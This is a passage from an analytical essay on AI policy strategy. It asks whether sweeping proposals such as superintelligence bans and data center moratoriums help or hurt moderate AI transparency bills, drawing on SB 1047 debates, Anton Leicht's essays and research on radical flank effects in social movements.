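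Sometimes a sponsor links the narrow proposal to the sweeping one himself. In November 2026 Casar proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs better AI, and suggested that some Republicans might support it. When asked how it would work, he pointed to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Schlangen, writing in Reason, then judged the skinny bill by the text of the broad one, complaining that it uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" once without defining it. The skinny bill would still be a ban, so this isn't an example of a moderate bill being discredited. But Casar wanted a proposal that could win Republican support, and he had tied it to one that critics were already attacking.

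Moderates can distance themselves from radicals by keeping their organizations separate and by publicly disavowing the radicals. The Center for AI Safety publicly disavowed John Sherman, its director of public engagement. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, the center parted with him a little over two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the language. Nathan Calvin, a lobbyist for the same center, tried to separate SB 1047 from its supporters' more alarming beliefs. He told KQED, a California public broadcaster, that people could support the bill without finding "AI-terminator" scenarios plausible.

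Opponents can still bring up a tie after it has been cut. Friedman had also reported that the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, co-founded a company that might sell compliance services under SB 1047. Hendrycks announced that he would divest. Ball acknowledged this in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047* but still used the episode to show how easily such conflicts of interest arise.

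Radicals can also distance themselves from moderates by attacking them. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argued that effective altruists had grown too close to AI companies and that "humanists" should take the lead. Frequent public quarrels between the two camps make it harder for an opponent to present them as one.

### Leicht's condition: radicals must be clearly distinct

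The AI policy commentator Anton Leicht made the fullest case that radicals can discredit moderates by association. His *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* appeared in September 2025, when Pause AI was gaining support and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares were about to release *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of superintelligence. Leicht accepted that radicals can help moderates, but he took the research on protest to mean that they help only if the public sees the moderates as "clearly distinct" and can't connect them to the radicals. He thought AI safety groups were very unlikely to meet that condition because the same funders would probably pay for both the protest movement and the policy organizations.

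Leicht had two further reasons for pessimism. First, few people know the arguments about AI safety in detail, so a movement's most visible members would shape how everyone else saw the subject. He noted that the downfall of Sam Bankman-Fried, a major donor to effective altruism, had already hurt the field, and he expected visible protests to get more coverage than that did. Second, he wrote that a movement "creates ammunition" for the field's determined opponents, who would blame the policy groups for any activist's misstep.

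Leicht also feared that organized activism would make genuine public concern look manufactured. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. He credited opposition that senators believed was grassroots and heard through figures such as Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn. If AI safety funders had organized that opposition, he argued, the moratorium's supporters could have dismissed it. He reported that senior Trump administration officials were already tracking AI safety funding and readily dismissed much of the advice they could trace to the field's major funders.

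The Senate vote doesn't fit Leicht's argument perfectly, because Pause AI had also campaigned against the moratorium and 99 senators still voted to remove it. Leicht explained that Bannon's effort dwarfed Pause AI's. That is plausible, but it implies that a radical flank has to be prominent before it can discredit others by association. A bill from Sanders would be prominent enough, but the Center for AI Policy's model law, which had no sponsor, would hardly be.

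The Austrian experiment supports Leicht's condition. In Simpson and colleagues' experiments, the moderates gained support without disavowing the radicals, but nobody had told participants that the two groups shared a funder, which is the situation Leicht had in mind.

Leicht's essay is also about movements rather than bills. Much of his case rests on the fact that a funder who helps build a movement can't control what its members say or which causes they adopt later. A draft law has a fixed text, and its drafters can decide what goes in it. But his point about shared funding applies equally to draft laws.

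### "Poisoning the well" and the data center moratorium

People working on AI policy were arguing about this before Leicht wrote. In one online discussion, a participant complained that advocates thought too much about the Overton window and too little about "poisoning the well", in which a radical proposal makes the people who proposed it, their allies and their ideas look unreasonable. The participant argued that policymakers have little time to study each proposal, so they rely on signs of credibility and consensus. The participant preferred a series of small laws. A reporting requirement, for example, creates an office with trained staff and legal authority, which a later law can expand.

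One writer knew of little systematic evidence on whether extreme proposals help or hurt moderate ones, but had often heard people cite "bombing data centers" as an example of an extreme AI policy. Sometimes the example seemed to make milder ideas look reasonable, and sometimes people used it to argue that the "doomers" weren't worth listening to.

Another participant had asked roughly 20 to 40 policymakers what annoyed them in meetings, and none had complained that ideas were too radical. The closest complaint was about visitors who didn't understand the obstacles to their plan, such as which committee had to approve it. This is only weak evidence against the theory that extreme proposals discredit moderate ones, because a congressional aide can enjoy a meeting about a radical idea and still advise the boss to avoid everyone connected with it.

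In March 2026, as Sanders prepared his data center moratorium, a writer concerned about AI risk warned that it would tie AI safety to left-wing populism. Much of the public opposition to data centers came from complaints about water and energy. The writer expected opponents to describe later AI regulation as environmentalism disguised as safety policy, which would make serious limits on computing power harder to pass. The writer also thought the bill might do some good if it made it acceptable to discuss a pause and then failed.

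Data center politics have so far split less cleanly along party lines than the warning implied. Sanders first called for a moratorium in late 2025, and most Democrats who were asked about it rejected it. By August 2026, Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) found candidates across the political spectrum calling for state-level pauses, and some Republicans worrying that anger over data centers would hurt them. A proposal also carries less stigma when AI companies are asking for something similar. When Sanders and Casar introduced their superintelligence bill in September 2026, Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) placed it amid calls from industry and government for a pause on the most advanced AI.

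But that evidence is about data centers, and the warning was about safety legislation. A Republican can oppose a data center because of electricity prices and still see an AI testing bill as a progressive project.

### Cases in which opponents made the link

The clearest case involving an extreme draft is Chilson's essay in Reason, which attacked SB 1047 alongside the Center for AI Policy's model law. Chilson had written on X that the model law should "SLAM the Overton window shut". Another critic, Jeremiah Johnson, said the model law would only hurt the cause of regulation. Mowshowitz suspected that Johnson hoped to make this come true by getting people to believe it. Opponents of regulation have a reason to tell advocates that bold drafts backfire, whether or not they do.

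Ball's article against SB 1047, written in 2024 as the bill neared its final vote, contains the most thorough linking. He cited three more drastic proposals:

- The Center for AI Safety had suggested strict regulation of models trained with more than 10^23 operations, a thousandth of SB 1047's threshold.
- Gladstone AI had suggested making it a felony to release the weights of fairly small models.
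- The startup Conjecture wanted a single international consortium, outside of which all advanced AI development would be illegal.

Only the first proposal came from a co-sponsor of SB 1047. It is fair evidence of what that group wanted, and a legislator could reasonably ask about it. Gladstone and Conjecture had no stated role in the bill, so using their proposals against it depends on treating everyone worried about AI catastrophe as one camp. Ball also named the Center for AI Policy as one of the groups run by "doomers", but he didn't mention its model law.

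Other opponents attacked SB 1047 by criticizing its supporters, without citing any draft. In July 2024, Fortune (2024) quoted Garry Tan, head of the startup accelerator Y Combinator, responding to a list of organizations with ties to effective altruism that backed the bill: "EA just doing EA things." From the New World's *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill* conceded that amendments had improved the bill, but attributed it to "Doomer billionaires" who believed in human extinction and paid the salaries of its co-sponsor. The article also quoted Representative Zoe Lofgren, who objected that the bill lacked evidence, would harm open-source development, used arbitrary thresholds and dealt with federal matters. She had not mentioned billionaires; the article added them and said this made explicit what she had implied.

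In a more recent example, David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, warned in January 2026 that a "fit of pessimism" could make the United States lose the AI race. Fortune (2026) reported his complaint about 1,200 state AI laws together with Sanders' call for a data center moratorium, as parts of a single approach that overregulates AI. A reader would therefore group disclosure rules with a ban on building data centers.

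### Whether mild bills get the label anyway

Many advocates reply that opponents call every AI bill extreme, so restraint gains them little. Their main example is SB 1047, which met fierce opposition even though its supporters had presented it as light-touch regulation. After the veto, some supporters talked of allying with unions and other critics of technology in a much broader legislative effort, according to Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?*

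Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), published two days before the veto, best supports this reply. People had called the bill everything from "light-touch" to "authoritarian", and several of the harsher claims were false. Critics said developers would have to prove that no possible use of a model could cause a catastrophe, but the text at the time asked for "reasonable assurance" and stated that this did not mean certainty. Y Combinator promoted the idea that programmers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse, but the bill required developers to submit safety plans under penalty of perjury, which in California requires knowingly lying. Others said the bill would burden startups and academics, but it covered only models that cost over $100 million to train or over $10 million to fine-tune.

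These claims affected the bill. Brookings judged that the false claim about certainty probably helped persuade legislators to replace "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", which likely made the safety requirement less rigorous. Legislators also replaced the perjury penalty with ordinary civil liability.

The claims about prison and proof of safety resemble what the Center for AI Policy's model law would actually have done, but Brookings' account offers no evidence that people confused it with SB 1047. The jail claim grew out of the word "perjury" in SB 1047 itself, and a confusing phrase in the bill may have encouraged the claim that its shutdown requirement would kill open-source AI. Opponents could have made both of these claims even if the model law had never existed.

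Some opponents also objected to SB 1047 itself and could find it extreme without a radical flank. A coalition letter published by R Street, a free-market think tank, acknowledged that the bill would ban no existing open-source model but predicted that it would gradually phase out open models near the frontier. A critic at AEI, a conservative think tank, argued that the bill wasn't "common-sense" because it gave a new agency serious power, and accused its advocates of playing down how much it required.

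Opponents have used similar language against milder measures. Leading the Future, a political group funded by AI investors, said that "bills like the RAISE Act" threatened American competitiveness and national security, in a statement carried by Newsio (2025). Sacks accused the AI company Anthropic of "fear-mongering" and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), from the conservative group Foundation for Freedom Online, attacked outside safety evaluators by comparing them with the "censorship industry" of the social media era. That comparison links the evaluators to a different cause rather than to any AI draft.

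Even if the label always comes, a draft can do harm by making it more believable. Let r be the share of legislators who hear the label, b the share of those who believe it, and d the share of believers who switch from yes to no as a result. Then

Share of votes lost = r × b × d

Suppose every member of a 100-seat chamber hears that a transparency bill is authoritarian, and half of those who believe it switch their votes from yes to no. If 20 members would believe this even without an extreme proposal, the bill loses 10 votes. If an extreme proposal raises that number to 30, the bill loses 15 votes, five of them because of the proposal. If the number stays at 20, the proposal doesn't lose the bill any more votes, however often opponents bring it up.

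The reply from SB 1047 therefore settles only r, by showing that opponents will use the label. It doesn't show how many more people believe the label when opponents can point to a real draft. Ball's article suggests that a draft could matter here, because a specific number like 10^23 is more persuasive than a general remark about doomers. SB 1047 is also not a clean test of what happens without a radical flank, since the 2023 call for a pause came before it and the model law appeared while legislators were still considering it.

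### Whether the tactic has changed votes

None of these attacks comes with evidence that a legislator voted against a moderate bill because of a maximalist draft. Brookings' account shows that false claims changed a bill's text, but those claims were about the bill itself. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, reported that industry insiders and political groups were promoting a campaign to discredit AI safety groups over their funding, and that its arguments had gained ground with several politicians and the White House. This agrees with Leicht's report about administration officials, but both concern the groups' donors. They are evidence that discrediting by association works in Washington, but only weak evidence that an extreme draft law can discredit a moderate one.

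Election results offer little evidence that the tactic works. In June 2026 Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act and Leading the Future's top target, lost a Democratic primary for a House seat in New York. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) noted that the winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the act and also supported a moratorium on building data centers. Voters who thought Bores too extreme on AI would have had little reason to choose Lasher. Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future began attacking him, so the attention may have helped him. By October, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that the group had received no new donations in the previous quarter, while groups favoring AI safety had become a major source of campaign money.

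### Experiments on backlash

Two of the researchers who found that radical tactics help moderates had earlier found that such tactics hurt the radicals' own movement. *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments with a total of 3,399 participants (a figure from Psyciencia). The experiments compared reactions to less extreme protests and more extreme ones, such as blocking highways or vandalizing property, by movements that included animal rights, anti-abortion and anti-Trump groups. In all six, participants supported a movement less when it used more extreme actions, because they identified with it less. In the last three, which examined the process in more detail, participants saw the extreme actions as immoral and felt less emotional connection to the movement, then identified with it less.

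In five of the six experiments, participants also became less supportive of the movement's central cause. This result matters most for a moderate bill, because the bill depends on support for the cause. The drop was largely independent of people's ideology and previous views, so it occurred among sympathizers too.

Feinberg and colleagues didn't measure support for a separate moderate group, so their results are compatible with the later finding that moderates gain support. A person can turn against activists who block a highway, support their cause a little less, and still prefer a peaceful organization in the same movement. The evidence on whether extreme actions reduce support for the cause itself is mixed. The French climate experiment also found that they reduced support for policies, while Simpson and colleagues found no change.

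Ozden, in *Feinberg et al., 2020*, objected that every participant in the experimental setting read about a protest, whereas in ordinary life an extreme protest reaches many more people than a quiet one. A movement might therefore lose some support with each viewer and still gain from the extra attention. Another psychologist, van Zomeren, told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that research was still needed in other cultural and political contexts.

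The larger problem for draft laws is that Feinberg and colleagues tested tactics, and a proposal may not provoke the moral disapproval that started the process in their experiments. Some people could find a 20-year sentence for AI research itself immoral, but the study doesn't show whether they would react as its participants did. Simpson and colleagues' test of a radical agenda comes closer, but no opponent told their participants that the radical and moderate groups were really one. An experiment on association would need to give that message to only some participants.

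### Violence against AI companies

On April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The difference between agenda and tactics matters most for this attack. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters. According to Transformer, he had written online about the existential risks of AI and reportedly posted 34 messages on Pause AI's public chat server. Pause AI said it "unequivocally condemns" the attack and all forms of violence.

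An opponent could use the attack against a transparency bill, and the backlash experiments would then be more relevant than they are to any of the Sanders bills. Participants in those experiments reacted to harm and disruption, and firebombing a house is far more harmful than anything they read about. Any damage to the bill would be evidence about radical tactics and would not show that filing a ban harms moderate bills. Simpson and colleagues' experiments found no measurable harm from radical agendas, but this does not mean that moderate groups can safely ignore violence.

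Disavowing the attack is also simpler than disavowing a proposed ban. Pause AI could condemn the attack without giving up any of its demands, but a moderate group that disavows a ban has to criticize people who share many of its fears and perhaps its funders over how far the law should go.

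## How an extreme proposal can change bargaining and the terms of debate

Contrast and association both depend on how people see a moderate bill. A sweeping proposal could also change the bill's chances without changing anyone's impression of it. The proposal might change what is likely to happen if the bill fails, or what legislators want from AI law.

### When a third option changes a vote

Suppose AI policies lie on a line from 0 to 10, with present law at 0, a moderate bill at 4 and a maximalist draft at 10. The legislator with the deciding vote is at 3 and prefers whichever policy is nearest. The moderate bill is 1 unit away, present law is 3 and the draft is 7, so the legislator votes for the bill. The legislator would vote the same way without the draft, because the bill would still be closer than present law.

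The sweeping draft can change this legislator's vote only if it makes the moderate bill seem closer to or further from the legislator's own position, has a real chance of becoming law, or shifts that position. Because this legislator already supports the bill, the only possible change is a lost vote. Any votes the draft could gain for the bill would come from legislators whose positions are closer to present law.

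One of them might be at 1.5, which is 1.5 units from present law and 2.5 from the bill. This legislator votes no. Now let p be the chance that the maximalist draft becomes law if the moderate bill fails. Voting no then leads to an expected distance of

p × 8.5 + (1 − p) × 1.5 = 1.5 + 7p

which exceeds 2.5 once p is above one in seven, or about 14 percent. A legislator at 1.9, who is nearly undecided, would switch at about 3 percent. A draft with a slim chance of passing can therefore win over people who were almost persuaded already, but it does little to firm opponents.

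The sweeping draft could change people's minds even if it were certain to fail. Anyone whose preferred policy moves past 2, the midpoint between present law and the moderate bill, will support the bill.

A live draft can also lose the moderate bill votes from legislators at the other end of the line. A legislator at 8 is 4 units from the moderate bill and only 2 from the draft, and might vote against the bill hoping to pass the draft later. By the same arithmetic, that gamble makes sense only if the draft has more than a two-in-three chance of passing, and no maximalist AI draft has come near that.

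### The threat of something worse

An AI company deciding whether to fight a moderate bill faces a similar calculation in money. Suppose the moderate bill would cost it $2 million and the maximalist law $100 million. If the company blocks the moderate bill, its expected cost is $100 million times the chance that the maximalist law passes. That exceeds $2 million once the chance is above 2 percent, so accepting the moderate bill can be cheaper even when the maximalist law is very unlikely to pass.

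The 2 percent figure assumes that accepting the moderate bill removes the threat of the maximalist law. If acceptance only makes that law less likely, the company gains only when the chance falls by more than 2 percentage points. A fall from 5 percent to 4 would save it an expected 1, less than the 2 that the bill costs. A company that sees a reporting law as the first step toward permits will expect acceptance to raise the chance, so a harsher maximalist proposal gives it more reason to fight the moderate bill.

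If it can instead spend 1 on lobbying and campaign donations to cut the chance of the maximalist law from 5 percent to half a percent, its total expected cost is 1.5. That is less than the cost of accepting the moderate bill, so it should fight both.

Threats of this kind have worked on companies when the radicals could carry them out themselves. Rainforest Action Network threatened the office-supply chain Staples with protests unless it sold more recycled paper, and Staples turned for help to the more moderate Environmental Defense Fund. Bernie Sanders, by contrast, would need a majority of Congress to impose a moratorium.

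Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the pro-safeguards group Public First Action, stated the threat explicitly in March 2026. The White House had just released a legislative framework that combined limited AI regulation with a bar on state rules. Carson said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Sanders pitches bill to block data centers* that betting so heavily on the framework was risky: "If they don't get that, plan B is Bernie at the moment." He was arguing, in effect, that p was higher than the White House assumed. He also had an interest in making that argument, because a worried industry is more likely to accept the safeguards his group wants.

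The same article described Sanders' data center moratorium as "all but certain to fail". That is consistent with Carson, because a bill with a 3 percent chance of passing is almost certain to fail and is still above the 2 percent threshold. But the bill would have needed either President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses, so its chance in 2026 was probably well under 3 percent.

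Local governments posed a more credible threat to the industry. Dozens of cities and counties, as well as some states, were considering pauses on data center construction, and each could act without waiting for Congress. Even so, the state bills that had made substantial progress were mostly modest ones to collect information about data centers, according to MultiState, a government relations firm. Bargaining under threat could explain that pattern, but so could legislatures' usual caution toward a new subject.

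The industry's visible response in those months was mostly to fight. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that political committees funded by AI companies and executives planned to spend tens of millions of dollars on the midterm elections. Mitch Jones of Food & Water Watch, the environmental group that had called for a national moratorium the previous October, took the spending as proof that the industry knew momentum was against it. He may have been right about the industry's mood, but spending money to defeat a threat isn't a concession to the moderates. Anthropic was an exception, but it gave Carson's group $20 million before Sanders introduced his bill, so the bill can't explain the gift. Earlier calls for a moratorium might have played some part.

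### Donations to moderate civil rights groups

Herbert Haines's study of the civil rights movement is the best-known field evidence for a positive radical flank effect. Haines measured the funding seven organizations received from outside sources, including individuals, churches, unions, foundations, corporations and government. He ranked the organizations from the most moderate, the National Urban League, to the most radical, the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee, with the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) among those in between. His 1984 article covered 1957 to 1970, and his 1988 book extended the figures back to 1952.

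Morgan (1990), in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*, a review of Haines's book, summarized how civil rights groups' income changed. The moderate groups' outside income generally rose from 1957, and the movement's total income grew dramatically during the 1960s. After 1965, income generally fell for the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee and the next most radical group, the Congress of Racial Equality. Haines concluded that the emergence of radical alternatives had led white donors to support the moderates.

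The figures count against the idea that radicals discredit everyone in their movement, because the moderates should then have lost money too. They are weaker evidence that radicals caused the gain. The moderate groups were winning court cases and leading marches in those years, and donors may have been responding to that. The split after 1965 is better evidence than the overall rise, since donors were by then treating radical and moderate groups differently. But donors who abandon a radical group don't necessarily give more to a moderate one as a result.

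In addition, Morgan noted that 46 percent of the income figures were estimated or missing. This was in large part because the Southern Christian Leadership Conference and the Congress of Racial Equality would not release complete records. Haines had fuller records for moderate organizations such as the NAACP, so the evidence that their income rose is stronger than the evidence on how it compared with the radicals' income.

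Haines's second argument is closer to the question about AI bills. Congress passed the Civil Rights Act in 1964 and the Voting Rights Act in 1965, along with major laws on poverty and schools, during a racial crisis in which many Black Americans seemed to be rejecting gradual, legal methods. These laws met long-standing demands of moderate groups, and Haines interpreted them as cases of officials choosing moderate demands over radical ones.

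The timing fits only some of the radicals Haines credited. Morgan named the Black Muslims and the Black Panthers among them, but the Black Panther Party formed in October 1966, after all four laws had passed. Neither group appears in the income figures. The crisis of 1964 and 1965 also included mass protest and street violence, so it is weak evidence of how Congress responds to an extreme bill that a senator files in the usual way.

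### Fossil-fuel divestment and the climate debate

The fossil fuel divestment campaign is a closer precedent, because it pursued a radical agenda by mostly ordinary means. In 2012 the environmentalist Bill McKibben and his group, 350.org, began urging students to press their universities to sell their holdings in fossil fuel companies. While other climate advocates wanted economy-wide carbon controls, McKibben called the fossil fuel industry "Public Enemy Number One" and set out to make it as disreputable as the tobacco industry.

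Todd Schifeling and Andrew Hoffman studied the American climate debate during the campaign. According to the University of Michigan's *A seemingly symbolic action shifted the climate change debate*, they analyzed about 42,000 articles published in 300 newspapers from 2011 to 2015. They used software to map which people and issues were linked in the coverage and tracked how close each was to the center of the map.

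Roberts, a journalist at Vox, described their method in *The McKibben effect* (2017). Schifeling and Hoffman first looked for a rise in mentions of McKibben, 350.org and divestment. They then traced how the demand came loose from the people who had made it and entered mainstream discussion. Finally, they looked for changes elsewhere in the debate. Their scores rest on eigenvectors, a tool from linear algebra. In a typical measure of this kind, the centrality c of issue i is

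cᵢ = (1/λ) × Σⱼ aᵢⱼ cⱼ

where aᵢⱼ is how strongly the coverage links issues i and j, and λ is a constant that sets the scale. An issue scores highly if the coverage links it to other issues that also score highly.

Before the second half of 2012, liberal and conservative climate issues were about equally central to the debate, and divestment was marginal. Between 2012 and 2013, divestment and the liberal issues both moved to the center. Their centrality fell from late 2014 to mid-2015 but stayed higher than before the divestment campaign. Centrality scores rose by 97 percent on average for liberal issues and by 134 percent for a carbon tax.

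A policy can become central in the news without gaining support, because an article attacking a carbon tax links it to other climate issues just as a favorable one does. Congress passed no carbon tax in those years, so the study shows that a moderate policy got more attention, but not that it got more votes.

Other events could also have moved the scores. Hurricane Sandy hit the East Coast in October 2012, just as the shift began, and President Obama announced a plan to cut carbon emissions in June 2013. Severe weather and carbon pollution were among the issues that moved toward the center, and the hurricane and the emissions plan would have brought both into the news even without McKibben's campaign. Schifeling and Hoffman had no comparison country where the same events occurred without the campaign.

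Their account of how divestment spread is more specific and harder to attribute to the weather. *How Bill McKibben's radical idea of fossil-fuel divestment transformed the climate debate*, published in The Conversation, describes how a moral attack on an industry became a discussion of "stranded assets", reserves of coal, oil and gas that their owners might never be able to sell. The phrase came from finance and appeared in business publications. Investors, insurers and the governor of the Bank of England took up the subject without having to agree with McKibben that the industry was an enemy.

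Naomi Klein's book *This Changes Everything*, which blamed capitalism for climate change, had a much smaller effect on the coverage. Schifeling and Hoffman suggested that radicals need a demand that mainstream institutions can restate in their own terms, and that a call to end capitalism is hard to restate that way. Their explanation is plausible, but it rests on one success and one failure.

The campaign may also have had more direct financial power than it is known for. Schifeling and Hoffman saw little effect on the share prices of major fossil fuel companies, but Becht, Pajuste and Toniolo (2023) later found that divestment pledges that went viral pushed down the share prices of companies with high carbon emissions, even those no one had divested from. If so, some of the attention to stranded assets may have come from investors protecting their money. Their response would be closer to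 a reaction to the threat of a maximalist law than to a change in the terms of debate.

Sanders's data center moratorium resembles the divestment campaign more closely than his superintelligence ban does. By September 2017, 749 institutions had joined the divestment campaign, and each decision was a small victory and a news story. Counties and cities can also adopt data center moratoriums one by one. Only Congress can pass a federal ban on superintelligence, so its supporters have no small victories to report along the way. But the ban may be easier to restate in mainstream terms, because an insurer could treat the loss of control over an AI system as a liability to price, much as investors treated unburnable coal as a bad asset.

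### How researchers choose their cases

Researchers chose to study the civil rights and divestment movements, both American, and a scholar looking for a radical flank effect may well start with a movement that succeeded. Chenoweth and Schock (2015), in *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?*, found this selection problem throughout the field. Most evidence of positive effects came from single movements, often in the United States, and nearly all of those movements sought liberal reforms in democracies with capable governments. Researchers also often counted donations or attention as success when the movement's aim was to change law or government.

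The narrow choice of countries matters little for AI bills, because an AI transparency law is itself a reform sought in a capable democracy. Confusing means with ends is a serious problem. Haines's main result concerns donations, and Schifeling and Hoffman's concerns news coverage, but a moderate AI group could get more of both while its bill dies in committee.

Studies with larger and less selective samples are less encouraging. Chenoweth and Schock cite William Gamson's random sample of 53 American protest groups from 1800 to 1945, in which less militant groups were no more likely to succeed when more militant ones shared their cause. They also cite Omar Wasow's finding that, in the 1960s and 1970s, more people voted Republican in counties near violent protests. Radicals may therefore have brought moderates money while turning voters against the politicians who had backed civil rights laws.

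Chenoweth and Schock studied 106 mainly nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006. Each sought to remove a government, expel an occupier or break away from a state. The researchers counted a campaign as successful only if it achieved its full aim within a year of its peak and made a visible difference to the outcome.

| Violent flank | Campaigns | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 35 (60%) |
| Any | 48 | 22 (46%) |
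| Inside the campaign | 29 | 12 (41%) |
| Separate group in the same country | 19 | 10 (53%) |

The gap of about 14 points between campaigns with and without a violent flank was not statistically significant. A 95 percent confidence interval calculated from the counts runs from 33 points worse to 4 points better, so a large benefit from violence fits the data poorly. After adjusting for population, campaigns with a violent flank also drew about 50,000 participants at their peak, compared with about 100,000 for the others. Larger campaigns succeeded more often, so violence may have done harm by reducing participation. But Chenoweth and Schock acknowledged that small campaigns could instead have led to the formation of armed groups.

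In a later review, *The Role of Violence in Nonviolent Resistance* (2023), Chenoweth judged that organized armed violence appears to reduce a nonviolent movement's chances and that unarmed violence such as rioting has less clear effects. These results concern methods rather than aims. Chenoweth and Schock deliberately studied only campaigns with drastic aims, to keep differences in aims from confusing the comparison, so their data can't show whether drastic aims help or hurt a moderate group.

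### Cases closer to lawmaking

McCammon, Bergner and Arch studied a rare legislative example in *Are You One of Those Women?* (2015), the Texas women's movement's campaign from the late 1950s to the early 1970s for an Equal Legal Rights Amendment to the state constitution. They found that open conflict inside the movement helped because moderate women could publicly separate themselves from the radicals, which made it easier to approach the political establishment. Texas voters approved the amendment in 1972. This is a single, successful case, so it is open to Chenoweth and Schock's objection.

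An extreme proposal's effect may also depend on how much discretion officials have. *The Radical Flank Revisited* examined opposition to American hydroelectric plants from 1987 to 2019. The radical flank effect was stronger and companies did worse where regulators had wide discretion, but the effect reversed and companies did better where regulators had little. A legislature writing a new law has very wide discretion, which would favor the moderates, while an agency enforcing a reporting rule has much less. However, licensing a dam is very different from writing an AI statute, and companies can relocate AI research more easily than a hydroelectric plant.

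The best strategy for moderates could also depend on the stage of a campaign. In *Waves of Contention*, Robnett, Glasser and Trammell (2015) found that when the state is not repressing a movement, moderates benefit from distancing themselves from radicals after the movement has won concessions or passed its peak. California and New York have already passed transparency laws, so by this account, the groups that won them now have more to gain from distancing themselves from radicals.

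### Leicht's case against a pause

Anton Leicht's 2025 warning was about building a protest movement. In *Press Play To Continue*, published about a week after Sanders introduced the data center moratorium, he made a separate case against demanding a pause. He was writing for people who care mainly about catastrophic risk, and he accepted that an extreme proposal can in principle help a moderate one.

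Leicht wrote that a radical flank helps when moderates share its broad goals but prefer softer means, and he thought the moratorium lacked such moderates. Its supporters came from the left and right edges of politics and had little in common except opposition to AI companies. Moderate Democrats such as Senators Mark Warner and John Fetterman rejected the idea outright rather than proposing a milder version. Senator Elissa Slotkin did have an AI proposal, but Leicht thought none of it addressed the same concerns.

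This argument depends on how broadly one defines the goal. If the goal is to slow AI down, Leicht is right that no moderate group was offering a milder version. If the goal is to prevent catastrophes, transparency and testing bills are the milder version, and Leicht supports them. His alternative plan starts with transparency, safety reporting and whistleblower protections, then builds a market for independent assessors, and finally adds narrow rules to fix the problems the assessors find. The first step closely matches the moderate bills that advocates hope a maximalist draft will help.

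Leicht also predicted that condemning the moratorium would become the easiest way for a politician to look balanced, because anyone promoting a tech policy could attack the pause to show that they weren't against growth. He presented this as a failure for pause advocates. It would hurt the pause itself, but it could help a moderate bill. A senator who says "I oppose the moratorium, and here is my reporting bill" uses the contrast as the Texas moderates did. The bill loses out only if senators treat condemning the pause as their whole AI policy.

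Leicht argued more convincingly that a politician taking ideas from the anti-AI coalition would probably choose the popular ones about jobs and leave out catastrophic risk, which sounds odd to many voters. The debate would then shift toward retraining programs and electricity prices. He said climate campaigners have less of this problem because almost any measure that cuts emissions serves their aim.

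Leicht also argued that a diluted pause would be worse than none. An American pause without an enforceable treaty would push computing power, money and researchers to other countries, some of them less democratic. Treaties take years, and he expected the coalition's politicians to pass the domestic part first because they would want a victory before the presidential primaries. His ranking doesn't fit on the 0-to-10 line, where a compromise always lies between the two ends, because he thinks a halfway pause is worse than both present law and a complete one.

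This last argument combines a judgment about the merits of a pause with a forecast of which kind Congress would pass. Someone could accept all of it and still expect the moratorium bill to help a transparency law, as long as the moratorium itself never passes. Leicht's view is that AI development is going better than anyone could reasonably have hoped, with private companies competing and democracies controlling most of the supply chain. If true, that is a reason not to stop development, but it doesn't affect whether a failed attempt to stop it makes other bills easier to pass.

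### The reply from a pause advocate

An advocate of an international pause answered Leicht section by section. On the merits, the advocate argued that a pause would allow time to improve the situation and that competition between companies is a danger rather than a safeguard. The advocate added that some people worried about extinction would welcome even the delay from a data center moratorium. Transparency rules and audits are meant to reveal whether a system is too dangerous, but the advocate argued that nobody offering them explains what to do if one is.

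That last objection also matters politically. If moderate bills and a pause are successive steps, with audits first and a halt later if the audits go badly, a pause proposal adds the final step that the moderates' plan lacks. It also confirms the suspicion of opponents who call a reporting law the first step toward shutting down the industry.

The advocate thought Leicht treated public opinion as too fixed, since concern about AI was rising quickly. In the advocate's view, arguing for an international pause would spread awareness of the risks and build support for other measures against them, such as controls on computing hardware. The advocate doubted that an American-only pause would become law, because the national security establishment would resist it and the president would either veto it or seek an international agreement.

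Leicht found that prediction far too specific. It assumed that officials would be strong enough to delay a popular pause through months or years of negotiation, yet unable or unwilling to stop it. He agreed with the advocate that an anti-AI movement would grow whatever safety groups did, but he feared that safety groups might attach their cause to that movement without being able to steer it.

The advocate considered such an outcome unlikely and added that "pause AI" is an obvious idea that others would have proposed anyway. If so, one group's silence would change little. This equally weakens Leicht's warning and the case for writing a maximalist draft to help moderates.

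### From fringe to accepted

Sanders claimed that the terms of debate were already changing before he introduced his bill. In *Yes. We Need a Moratorium On Data Center Construction*, a statement from February 23, 2026, he recalled that people had seen his proposal a few months earlier as "a radical, fringe and Luddite idea". By then, the mayor of Denver had announced a moratorium, following other local and state officials. Jones described a similar change, saying that most people dismissed Food & Water Watch's call in October 2025 but that other groups joined it within months.

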